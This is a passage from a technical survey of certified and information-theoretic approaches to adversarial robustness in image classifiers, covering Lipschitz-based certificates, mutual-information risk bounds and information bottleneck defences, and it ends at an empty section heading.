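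### When the Gaussian fit is inexact

Real representations are never exactly Gaussian. The theorem gives the radius only for an exact fit, but the derivation above assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, so the radius is valid however bad the fit is. A bad fit can only reduce the share of images that get a correct label and a useful radius.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues limit this loss with a short argument. Let P be the true distribution of representations, Q the fitted mixture of Gaussians, and C the set of representations that the decoder certifies at some chosen radius. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set, so

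P(C) ≥ Q(C) − TV(P, Q)

Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly Q approximates P:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

Together these give a loss of at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A divergence of 2 allows a loss of 100 points, so the bound rules nothing out.

A divergence of 2 is easy to reach in a representation with 128 entries, the size used in the experiments, because divergences add up over independent directions. If the fitted variance of a single Gaussian class were 30% too large in each of 128 directions, the divergence would be about 2.02. The paper reports no KL values, but it does report that every class passed Mardia's test, which checks whether the data are lopsided or have unusually heavy or light tails. A distribution can pass that test and still have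 a large divergence from the fitted Gaussian.

The proof also ignores the labels. C contains every certified representation, including those that the decoder certifies with the wrong label, so the argument bounds the share of images with a certificate rather than the certified accuracy, which counts only images certified with the correct label. Applying the same steps to the joint distribution of representation and label would fix this, but the resulting divergence would be at least as large. A second gap is that L varies from image to image, so two images with the same representation can have different input radii. In that case, no fixed set C of representations describes which images have a certificate.

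None of this affects a certified accuracy measured on test images, since anyone with labelled images can count the certified ones directly.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The encoder in the experiments was FARE-4, an adversarially fine-tuned version of the image encoder in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Emmanouilidis and colleagues froze it and trained a few extra layers on top, with a loss that separates the classes and makes each one spread equally in all directions. They compared the result with published figures for randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image and gives a certified radius that is correct with high probability. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with radii in ℓ2:

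| Method | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 86.2 | 81.0 | 54.4 | 34.8 |
| Ensemble of smoothed classifiers | 72.6 | 67.0 | 60.2 | 39.5 |
| Nearest ellipsoid | 90.14 | 84.5 | 78.2 | 40.5 |

On ImageNet, the nearest-ellipsoid classifier's strongest competitors use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the added noise before classifying. DensePure, the better of the two, has a certified accuracy of 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2. The other has 54.3% and 29.5%, and the nearest-ellipsoid classifier has 45.7% and 31.1%. The nearest-ellipsoid classifier took 2.7 minutes per image, about as long as ordinary randomized smoothing (3.0 minutes), while the diffusion methods took 36.5 and 25.6 minutes.

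### Sampled estimates of the Lipschitz constant

These results depend on a Lipschitz constant whose value nobody has proved. Computing such a constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, as Khan and colleagues note, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimated it with a method called CLEVER.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, which estimates how quickly the gap between two class scores can change. For a smooth function, the local constant L is the length of the longest gradient in the ball. CLEVER picks 1,024 random points in the ball, records the longest gradient among them, and repeats this 500 times. Because the longest gradient in a sample is usually shorter than the true maximum, CLEVER extrapolates using extreme value theory. According to this theory, the maxima of large samples follow one of three families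 of distributions, if they settle into a stable pattern at all. CLEVER fits the family with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima and uses the fitted upper end as its estimate of L. The score is min(gap/L, R), with R = 5 in the original experiments.

The estimate can be too low, which makes the score too high. Weng and colleagues checked for this by searching for adversarial examples whose distance from the original image was smaller than the score. On 100 ImageNet images with random target classes, the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack found one for 2% of images on ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and for 23% on Inception-v3. If the score were a valid certificate, no such examples would exist. The true percentages are at least this high, because the attack may have missed some examples.

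*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error has no limit. Rounding each pixel value to one of 255 steps masks the gradient, as rounding the class scores did in the earlier example, so CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and reports the highest possible robustness. A function with jumps between steps has no Lipschitz constant. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp gives it one, but random points almost never land on a ramp, so CLEVER's estimate is still almost always zero. Goodfellow's objection is that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score doesn't guarantee robustness.

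Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that one can replace such a step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This works when the evaluator knows the step is there. The result is still an estimate, not a proof, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also describes CLEVER as a way of estimating the Lipschitz constant.

The certified accuracies in the table are therefore conditional on the estimate. If the true constant were twice the estimate for every image, the 78.2% reported at radius 0.5 would hold only at radius 0.25. Unlike the smoothing methods in the same table, this method has no known probability of error. Khan and colleagues had the same problem because they enforced their encoder's constant by penalising violations at randomly sampled points, and they call their robustness empirical instead of certified.

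### The encoder gap in sparse coding

Some encoders are simple enough for an exact proof. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, study one that describes each image as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. The patterns, called atoms, are the columns of a matrix D and have length 1. The representation is

g(x) = the z that minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

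The first term favors accurate reconstruction of the image, and the second favors using few atoms. (This λ is a setting chosen before training, not the eigenvalue above.) A linear decoder then assigns the label.

The representation is stable as long as the attacker cannot bring new atoms into use. At the minimum, every atom in use has an absolute correlation of exactly λ with the part of the image that the reconstruction misses, and every other atom has an absolute correlation of at most λ. An atom's slack is λ minus its absolute correlation, which measures how far the atom is from coming into use. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)th smallest slack, so when it is large, all but s of the atoms are far from coming into use.

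Sulam and colleagues prove that if τ_s is greater than 2ν, no perturbation of ℓ2 length ν or less moves the representation by more than

ν / √(1 − η_s)

where η_s measures how far any s atoms are from being perpendicular to one another. Within the gap, the encoder therefore has a proved Lipschitz constant of 1/√(1 − η_s). Let ρ be the lead of the top class score and c_W the largest distance between two of the decoder's weight vectors. The label is safe up to

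min( τ_s/2 , ρ√(1 − η_s)/c_W )

This is the composed radius from the start of the section. The first term is the range over which a Lipschitz constant holds, and the second is a decoder radius divided by that constant.

Computing η_s exactly is intractable in general, but adding up correlations between atoms gives an upper limit that can take its place. Anyone using the certificate can also choose the s that gives the largest radius. Suppose λ = 0.2, the slacks of five atoms are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.18, and ρ/c_W is 0.10. If the upper limits on η_s are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80 for s = 2, 3 and 4, the radii are:

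| s | Half the encoder gap | Margin term | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Allowing more atoms widens the gap but weakens the guarantee that the decoder's margin provides, and here the best compromise is s = 3.

Raising λ also tends to widen the gap. No slack can be larger than λ, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2. But a larger λ makes the representation cruder, which lowers accuracy. Sulam and colleagues saw this trade-off between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3 on MNIST, using 256 atoms and 200 test images. Their certified accuracies were comparable to those of randomized smoothing. Their certificate is deterministic and quick to compute, and the same trained model can be used for every radius.

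They also bound the difference between the robust loss on training images and on new ones. This difference is at most √((d + 1)p/m) times the largest possible loss, ignoring logarithmic factors, for images with d pixels, p atoms and m training images. With MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, the factor is about 1.8, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and is uninformative. The certificate for individual images doesn't depend on this bound.

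The method is difficult to extend to realistic image encoders. Convolutional dictionaries contain highly correlated, shifted copies of the same pattern, and the researchers warn that the method's conditions on correlation may then be too strict to meet.

### Certifying a decoder when the encoder is remote

Companies sell access to encoders without releasing the weights. A client sends in images, receives representations and trains a decoder on them. The client can compute a certified radius for the decoder's input, but converting it into a radius for the image requires information about the encoder. In *REaaS*, Qu, Jia and Gong (2023) asked how little the provider has to reveal.

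For each image, the client can use any method to compute a radius r around the representation within which the decoder's label cannot change. The client sends r to the provider along with the image. The provider returns an input radius within which any change to the image is guaranteed to move the representation by at most r.

The provider finds that radius by binary search between 0 and 10. For each trial radius, it applies CROWN, an algorithm that bounds every output of a network between two linear functions throughout the input ball. These functions limit how far each entry of the representation can rise or fall. The provider takes the larger limit for each entry, and the square root of the sum of their squares is an upper bound on the encoder sensitivity. If this bound is below r, the search tries a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one. The test may reject a safe radius, but it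 never accepts an unsafe one, so the radius it certifies is proven safe.

Without this service, the client could apply randomized smoothing to the encoder and decoder together, but that took 100,000 queries per test image and 25 per training image in these experiments. The new service needs two queries per test image and one per training image. On CIFAR-10, it also reduced the provider's computing time per test image from 74 seconds to about one second.

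Qu and colleagues also measured what the client loses by not having the encoder's weights. They pretrained an encoder on Tiny-ImageNet and compared average certified ℓ2 radii, counting misclassified images as zero:

| Client's task | CROWN, remote encoder | CROWN, full access | Smoothing, remote encoder | Smoothing, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.138 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.188 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.302 |
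| STL-10 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

With CROWN, certifying the two parts separately reduced the average radius by 10% to 12%. This loss is small given that the separate calculation ignores the direction in which the representation moves. However, the certified radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.171 on CIFAR-10 guarantees safety against ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.003, less than one brightness level.

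The encoder had to be trained for this purpose, with a penalty on how much its layers can stretch their inputs. On SVHN with a smoothed decoder, the average radius was 0.275 with this encoder, 0.011 with a standard one and 0.014 with an adversarially pretrained one. The adversarially pretrained encoder may be more robust than 0.014 suggests, but CROWN could not prove it. The specially trained encoder was also tiny, with four convolutional layers of at most 32 channels. The computation CROWN needs grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the widest layer's size, which rules out an encoder as large as CLIP's.

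A provider might worry that returning certified radii helps competitors copy the encoder. In one test, classifiers built on a stolen copy had 62.3% accuracy when the thief used only representations, and at most 63.4% when the thief also used certified radii and made twice as many queries. The client also takes a risk, because it cannot check the returned radius and has to trust the provider.

### Smoothing the encoder

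Averaging an encoder's output over random noise gives a provable bound on the averaged encoder's Lipschitz constant, whatever the network. If every representation has length at most 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at most √(2/π)/σ. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses the Lipschitz continuity of a smoothed encoder to certify classifiers trained on a few examples per class.

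Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive a guarantee for decoders that compare directions, as CLIP's does. Let q be the average cosine similarity between the representation of x and those of its noisy copies, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, every attack of ℓ2 length ε leaves the smoothed representation with a cosine similarity to the clean one of at least

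2Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(q) is greater than ε/σ. With q = 0.95 and ε = σ = 0.25, the guaranteed similarity is 0.48. Ordinary encoders tend to have a low q because noise disturbs them, so Xia and colleagues add a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the representation after it. In practice q comes from a finite number of noisy copies, so a guarantee computed this way holds with high probability instead of certainty.

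### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| Construction | Bound on the encoder | Main requirement | Guarantee for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest ellipsoid | Sampled estimate | The estimate is not too low | Conditional on the estimate |
| Sparse coding | Proved within the encoder gap | A one-layer encoder with weakly correlated atoms | Certain |
| Remote encoder | Proved with CROWN | A small encoder and an honest provider | Certain, or highly probable if the decoder uses smoothing |

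The table omits the Gaussian assumption because the nearest-ellipsoid radius doesn't need it. Replacing the sampled constant with a proved one would turn that radius into a certificate. CROWN requires too much computation for an encoder of that size, so smoothing is the more realistic option, but it would require new accuracy measurements and many passes through the encoder for each image.

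## How much information the representation keeps under attack

Distances between representations depend on the choice of coordinates. Mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another, avoids that problem. For a random image X and its representation Z, it is

I(X; Z) = E[ log( p(x, z) / (p(x)p(z)) ) ]

The ratio compares how often x and z occur together with how often they would if they were independent. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the encoder is deterministic and Z takes only finitely many values, I(X; Z) equals the entropy of Z, which is −Σ p log p over those values. On CIFAR-10, I(X; Z) would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, for an encoder that output only the correct class, and about 0.67 nats for one that output only "animal" or "vehicle". Replacing g(x) by Ag(x) for an invertible matrix A does not change I(X; Z), because g(x) and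 Ag(x) determine each other.

### Moving the whole distribution of images

Mutual information is defined for a distribution of images, not for a single image. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, therefore let the attacker change the distribution, within a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance. As *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains informally, two distributions are within ε in this distance if we can turn one into the other by moving each point by at most ε.

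Their first lemma connects this attacker to the ordinary one. If X′ is a random image from an altered distribution and Y is the true label, then

adversarial risk of f = max over X′ within ε of X of Pr[ f(X′) ≠ Y ]

In the proof, an ordinary attacker replaces each image with a misclassified one from its ε-ball, wherever one exists. The resulting distribution is allowed, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, an allowed distribution moves every image by at most ε, so an ordinary attacker could cause any error it causes.

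The lemma leaves open which label goes with which altered image. The error rate depends on this pairing, and a distribution of images alone doesn't determine it. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, study a version in which the attacker alters the distribution of each class separately, and give conditions under which its risk equals the usual adversarial risk. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) also proves an equality of this kind for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values.

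Other Wasserstein distances limit the average movement, so the attacker can move a few images a long way. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) bounds the resulting risk. If the average movement is at most μ, then at most a fraction μ/R of the data can move farther than R. The risk on the new distribution is therefore at most the adversarial risk at radius R plus μ/R. With μ = 0.02 and R = 0.5, the bound is four percentage points above the adversarial risk.

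### A limit on the risk of every decoder

Zhu and colleagues define the representation vulnerability of an encoder as the most information that an allowed change can remove:

RV(g) = max over X′ within ε of X of [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ]

It is never negative, since the attacker may leave the images alone. Subtracting it from the clean information gives the worst-case information, I_worst = I(X; g(X)) − RV(g). If K classes are equally common, every decoder h satisfies

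adversarial risk of h∘g ≥ 1 − (I_worst + log 2) / log K

The proof takes any allowed X′ and uses two standard results. Fano's inequality states that a guess carrying little information about the label must often be wrong. The data-processing inequality implies that the guess h(g(X′)) can't carry more information about the label than g(X′) carries about X′. Choosing the X′ for which g(X′) carries the least information about X′ gives the bound. The proof uses only the easy direction of the lemma, so the unclear pairing of images and labels doesn't affect it.

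With ten classes, log K is 2.30 and log 2 is 0.69. If the worst-case information is 1.0 nat, the risk is at least 1 − 1.69/2.30, or about 26%, for any decoder. Above about 1.6 nats, the bound is negative and doesn't constrain the risk.

Part of this weakness comes from a simplification. The full form of Fano's inequality relates the information to the risk e by

I_worst ≥ log K − H₂(e) − e log(K − 1)

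where H₂(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. Zhu and colleagues use a common shortcut that replaces H₂(e) with its maximum, log 2, and K − 1 with K. The full form costs nothing extra and gives stronger limits for ten classes:

| Worst-case information (nats) | Minimum risk, simplified bound | Minimum risk, full inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% |
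| 1.0 | 26% | 31% |
| 1.61 | 0% | 13% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 5% |

In the first row, the representation reveals nothing, so 90% is the exact risk of guessing.

### Enough information does not guarantee robustness

High worst-case information is necessary for low adversarial risk but not sufficient, because the information may have nothing to do with the label. Suppose an encoder outputs only which of ten equally common background categories a picture belongs to. The background is unrelated to the class, and the attacker cannot change its category within the budget. The worst-case information is then 2.30 nats, and the bound allows a risk of zero, but every decoder has a risk of 90%.

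The bound can also be loose when all the information concerns the label. Suppose ten classes are arranged in a ring, and the representation of every clean image identifies its class. An attacker can leave the representation unchanged or shift it to the next class in the ring. Merging the classes in pairs removes the most information and leaves ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The simplified bound is then zero and the full bound is 13%. But the lowest possible risk is 50%, because a decoder can protect a class only by assigning both of its possible representations to it, and can therefore protect at most five of the ten.

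A low representation vulnerability is even weaker evidence, because an encoder that maps every image to the same point has a vulnerability of zero. In one simple case, vulnerability does follow the damage closely. Zhu and colleagues consider two Gaussian classes and an encoder that outputs only the sign of w·x. Let A be the adversarial risk of the best decoder minus its clean risk. Their proof, with a missing factor of one half restored, gives

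log 2 − H₂(½ − A/2) ≤ RV(g) ≤ log 2 − H₂(½ − A)

The two limits in the published theorem are swapped, but the paper's conclusion still holds when they are corrected. For A = 0.3, the vulnerability lies between 0.05 and 0.19 nats.

### Estimating the worst case

Nobody knows the true distribution of natural images, so Zhu and colleagues estimate information from samples with MINE, the mutual information neural estimator. It trains a second network T to give high values to real pairs of an image and its representation, and low values to mismatched pairs. The estimate is the highest value T can reach of

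E over real pairs of [T] − log E over mismatched pairs of [exp T]

With unlimited data and a perfect T, the estimate equals the mutual information. To estimate the worst case, the algorithm alternates between improving T and using PGD to move each sampled image within its ε-ball to lower the estimate. The result can be too low if T is weak or too high if the attack is weak.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they applied the estimate to the class scores of several networks. For networks with standard training, both the worst-case information and the accuracy under PGD were close to zero, while the upper bound on accuracy was about 30%. Adversarially trained networks had an accuracy of around 50% under PGD, with an upper bound of about 75%. A DenseNet121 had the highest worst-case information, 1.08 nats, which gives an upper bound of 77.0%. Across the networks, those with lower vulnerability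 tended to have a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy.

The paper's clean results show that the estimates are too low. The estimates for standard networks were at most 1.25 nats, which would limit their clean accuracy to 84% by the same inequality, but the simplest network in the study reached 86.3%. Its scores must carry at least 1.6 nats by the full inequality. The 77.0% limit on the DenseNet's robust accuracy is therefore not proved, because it was calculated from such an estimate. The correlation across networks is more credible, since an estimator can rank networks correctly even if its values are too low.

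### Training for worst-case information

The bound suggests training an encoder to keep as much information as possible under attack:

max over g of min over X′ within ε of X of I(X′; g(X′))

This objective needs no labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a small encoder with 64 outputs in this way, then froze it and fitted a two-layer head with labels. For comparison, they trained the same encoder to maximise clean information, and also trained the whole network with labels. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent:

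| Encoder training | Head training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean information | Standard | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| Clean information | Adversarial | 29.8 | 15.1 |
| Worst-case information | Standard | 62.5 | 14.1 |
| Worst-case information | Adversarial | 52.3 | 31.5 |
| With labels, standard | Trained jointly | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| With labels, adversarial | Trained jointly | 70.7 | 40.5 |

With the encoder trained for clean information, adversarially training only the head did not make the classifier robust, and it halved clean accuracy. The encoder trained for worst-case information supported a much better head, but still fell nine points short of adversarial training with labels. The shortfall was 35 points on MNIST, 25 on SVHN and 7 on Fashion-MNIST. The attack on CIFAR-10 had only seven steps, so the robust accuracies may be too high. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their results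 are not enough to produce strongly robust models.

### The information bottleneck

An older approach gives seemingly opposite advice, which is to keep as little information about the image as possible. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck, which trains an encoder to minimise

−I(Z; Y) + β I(Z; X)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the image. The two approaches don't have to conflict, because a ten-class label requires only 2.30 nats. The full form of Fano's inequality implies that the encoder must keep at least that much under attack to reach zero risk, and the bottleneck is designed to discard anything beyond it.

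Neither term is easy to compute for a neural network. The variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi and colleagues introduced, replaces the objective with an upper bound. Its encoder is random. For each image, it outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for every entry of the representation, then draws Z from that Gaussian. The decoder q(y|z) predicts the label. The loss for one image is

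E[ −log q(y|z) ] + (β/2) Σᵢ ( μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ² )

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second is the KL divergence between the image's Gaussian and a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. This divergence exceeds I(Z; X) by the divergence of the overall distribution of Z from the standard Gaussian, so minimising it lowers an upper bound on I(Z; X). The penalty pulls the means towards zero and keeps the noise large, so the Gaussians of different images overlap and the decoder can tell only a few groups apart. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), compares each image's Gaussian with one for its class, so it penalises only information beyond the label.

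The argument that compression makes a classifier robust is that if the representation keeps only what is relevant to the label, an attacker gains nothing by changing the rest of the image. Noise in the encoder should also mask small changes in the representation. Compression is therefore a natural remedy for the unnecessary features that Wang, Gao and Qi blamed for adversarial examples.

However, the objective has no term for the size of an input change. Suppose two features of an image each reveal the label perfectly, but an attacker can flip one with a change of 0.1 and the other only with a change of 10. I(Z; X) and I(Z; Y) are the same whichever feature the encoder keeps, so the objective doesn't favour the robust one. The noise argument has a similar gap, because training on clean images doesn't stop an attack from moving the mean by many times the noise.

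In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) built a two-feature problem that should favour the bottleneck. The sign of the first feature always gives the label, and its magnitude ranges up to 10. The sign of the second feature matches the label only 90% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeds 1. An ideal bottleneck would use only the first feature. The VIB classifier they trained also used the second, so an attacker could reduce its accuracy by changing that feature by 1.

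Real attacks may also mainly change the information that a bottleneck would keep. In *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to reproduce as much of each image as possible while a classifier had to label the image from the remainder. On ImageNet, PGD changed the class-relevant remainder by an average ℓ2 distance of 41.0 and the reproduced part by 16.6. Some of this difference is probably due to the method, because a generator that produces blurry images will leave most fine-grained noise in the remainder, whether or not the noise is adversarial.

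### Measuring sensitivity with Fisher information

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, add the missing term. For a random encoder with density p(z|x), they penalise the Fisher information

Φ(Z|X) = E[ ‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖² ]

which measures how quickly the distribution of the representation changes as the image changes. Like mutual information, it stays the same under any smooth invertible change of coordinates in the representation. Unlike mutual information, it depends on the scale of the input, as a measure of robustness should.

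If the encoder is linear with unit Gaussian noise, Z = GX + noise, then Φ is the sum of the squared entries of G. For the earlier encoder that multiplied one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, Φ is 10² + 0.1² = 100.01. The noise sets a natural unit for the representation because a movement matters only relative to the noise.

Pensia and colleagues prove that a limit on Φ also limits I(X; Z), so robustness in their sense implies compression. They don't prove the converse, which an argument for the ordinary bottleneck would need. They also show that the Fisher information of a prediction made from Z is no larger than that of Z, so no head can increase the sensitivity.

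The proof of another lemma shows that an attack moving x by ε changes the distribution of Z by a KL divergence of at most about ε²Φ/2, though the paper states this as an equality for any direction. In the linear example, a step of 0.1 along the first input gives a divergence of 0.5, which matches the formula, but the same step along the second gives only 0.00005.

This leads to a guarantee for a classifier that takes a majority vote over random draws of Z. Let the vote margin be the winning label's probability minus the runner-up's. For any η > 0, the share of images whose label survives every ℓ2 change up to ε is at least

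Pr[ vote margin > √η ] − ε²Φ/η

apart from a term that becomes negligible as ε shrinks. If 90% of images have a margin above 0.5, Φ is 10 and ε is 0.1, the share is at least 0.9 − 0.1/0.25, or 50%. Because of the neglected term, this is not a certificate at any particular budget. Zhu and colleagues make a related criticism, that Fisher information captures only average sensitivity to very small changes.

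A Gaussian example shows the effect of the Fisher penalty. The two classes have centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the variances of the two inputs are 2 and 0.2. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second input ten times the weight of the first and labels 99% of clean points correctly. An ℓ2 attack of size 1.1 reduces this to about 50%. A classifier with equal weights labels 91% of clean points correctly, and 62% under the same attack. As the penalty grows, the best weights become more equal, but the representation becomes noisier.

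On MNIST, the penalty lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy under FGSM from baselines of 14.3% for a one-layer network and 2.6% for a deeper one. Accuracies under PGD were lower but followed the same trend. Pensia and colleagues report that they could still defeat the classifier with stronger attacks.

### Replacing information with a kernel measure

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid estimating mutual information by using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of n images, a kernel function gives the similarity of every pair of images in a table K_X, and of every pair of representations in a table K_Z. The estimate is

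HSIC(X, Z) = tr(K_X C K_Z C) / (n − 1)²

where C is the matrix that subtracts averages from the tables. The value is high if similar images tend to have similar representations, and with suitable kernels the exact quantity is zero only if X and Z are independent. The training loss adds λₓHSIC(X, Z) and subtracts λ_yHSIC(Y, Z) at every layer.

HSIC(X, Z) provably limits how much the network's output can vary. If the inputs are Gaussian, it also limits how much an attack can change that output on average. The second result applies only to binary classifiers, and only to universal perturbations because it averages the effect of one fixed δ over all images.

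Without adversarial training, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD from 8.6% to 34.9%, and clean accuracy stayed at 95.3%. Removing the label term left the network guessing at random, and removing the image term lowered its accuracy under attack to 1.9%. HSIC(X, Z), which measures how much the representation depends on the image, was 3.45 in the final hidden layer of the ordinary network and 6.07 in the more robust one. These results therefore don't show that less dependence on the image makes a network more robust.

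The 8.6% for the ordinary network is also suspicious, since Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18 scored 0.00% under PGD with the same budget and number of steps. The researchers report AutoAttack results for adversarially trained networks, where the penalty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.05 to 1.5 points across three training methods and two networks. They describe the gain without adversarial training as modest.

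### When mutual information is infinite or constant

A more basic objection is that mutual information can be infinite even when the encoder shrinks every distance a thousandfold. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and the encoder is g(x) = x/1000, then anyone who knows g(x) exactly also knows x exactly. If we divide the range of X into n equal cells, the representation determines which cell X is in, which gives log n nats of information. Since n can be as large as we like, the mutual information is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses cells in this way to prove the result for deep networks.

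Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that I(X; Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights in a deterministic network if the images have a continuous distribution and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, such as tanh. An optimiser then has nothing to minimise. They add that the bottleneck objective would be a poor guide to robustness even where it is finite, because invertible transformations of the representation don't change it.

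Computers store numbers with finite precision, which keeps the information a representation holds about its input finite. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) relies on this. But a finite value can still be useless. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that if a network gives each of n images a different representation, the information is log n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 10.8 nats for any weights that keep the representations distinct.

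This objection is more serious for representation vulnerability than for the bound on risk. If the clean information is infinite, the vulnerability can be infinite for both good and bad encoders. The worst-case information can still be finite, because an attacker may be able to give many images exactly the same representation. The bound depends only on the worst-case information, so it remains valid.

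A better reply is to make the encoder random, as VIB and the Fisher version do. The added noise hides the later decimal places and makes the information finite. Amjad and Geiger accept this as a partial remedy but attribute the successes of bottleneck training to such changes rather than to the bottleneck principle. They suggest that directly penalising a representation's undesirable properties may be better.

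Estimates of this information are unreliable for related reasons. One common method divides the representation space into cells and counts the samples in each, but *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that this fails in high dimensions. For deterministic networks, *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that the estimates often reflect the geometry of the representation as measured by the chosen estimator. Such an estimate may still be useful, since clustering could matter for robustness, but it again depends on the choice of coordinates.

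This may be why studies disagree about adversarial training. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Terzi and colleagues found that it reduces the information in a network. But Zhu and colleagues' information estimates for clean images were higher with adversarial training (up to 1.75 nats) than without it.

Compression also conflicts less with accuracy than the information bottleneck suggests. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that if the image determines the label and the network makes no errors, every layer keeps all the information about the label, even though the layers may compress the image by different amounts.

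### Stronger attacks on bottleneck defences

Fischer and Alemi reported in 2020 that CEB bottleneck classifiers could outperform adversarially trained networks under PGD with no loss of clean accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues, including Alemi, retested VIB and CEB and concluded that gradient masking had probably inflated the earlier results.

On MNIST, VIB greatly improved accuracy under FGSM, but accuracy was implausibly high at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy, yet the VIB networks stayed above 10%. The researchers then ran 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.2 from several random starting points, and accuracy fell to zero as they added starting points.

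On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks were more accurate under 20-step PGD than an adversarially trained ResNet, which scored 45.8%. A stronger combination of attacks, including two from AutoAttack, reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied greatly with the random seed, and the best kept 15.8%. Its loss was nearly flat around the test image that the researchers plotted, which explains why gradient attacks made little progress. They called their experiments inconclusive because some CEB networks were significantly better than the undefended baseline and they couldn't explain the variation. The HSIC result of 34.9% comes from the same kind of PGD test that gave misleading scores here.

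Researchers have continued to modify the bottleneck. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) trained MNIST networks under FGSM attacks with budgets of 0.01 and 1.0. The stronger attack severely disrupted learning, but the ordinary bottleneck's compression term was nearly the same under both. A revised term that accounts for information that features provide only in combination differed between them. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) finds that bottleneck training is vulnerable to mislabelled training data, and proposes a version that outperforms its baselines under label noise and adversarial attacks. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) extends bottleneck training to networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses.

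*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the strongest baseline defence, and studies the information bottleneck as a way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy it causes.

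## Features that survive attack and features that do not

Mutual information does not distinguish a feature that an attacker can flip with a tiny change from one that an attacker can hardly move. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed definitions that separate the two. They argue that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Training rewards a classifier for using anything predictive, so the classifier learns these patterns, and attackers then alter them.

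### Useful, robust and non-robust features

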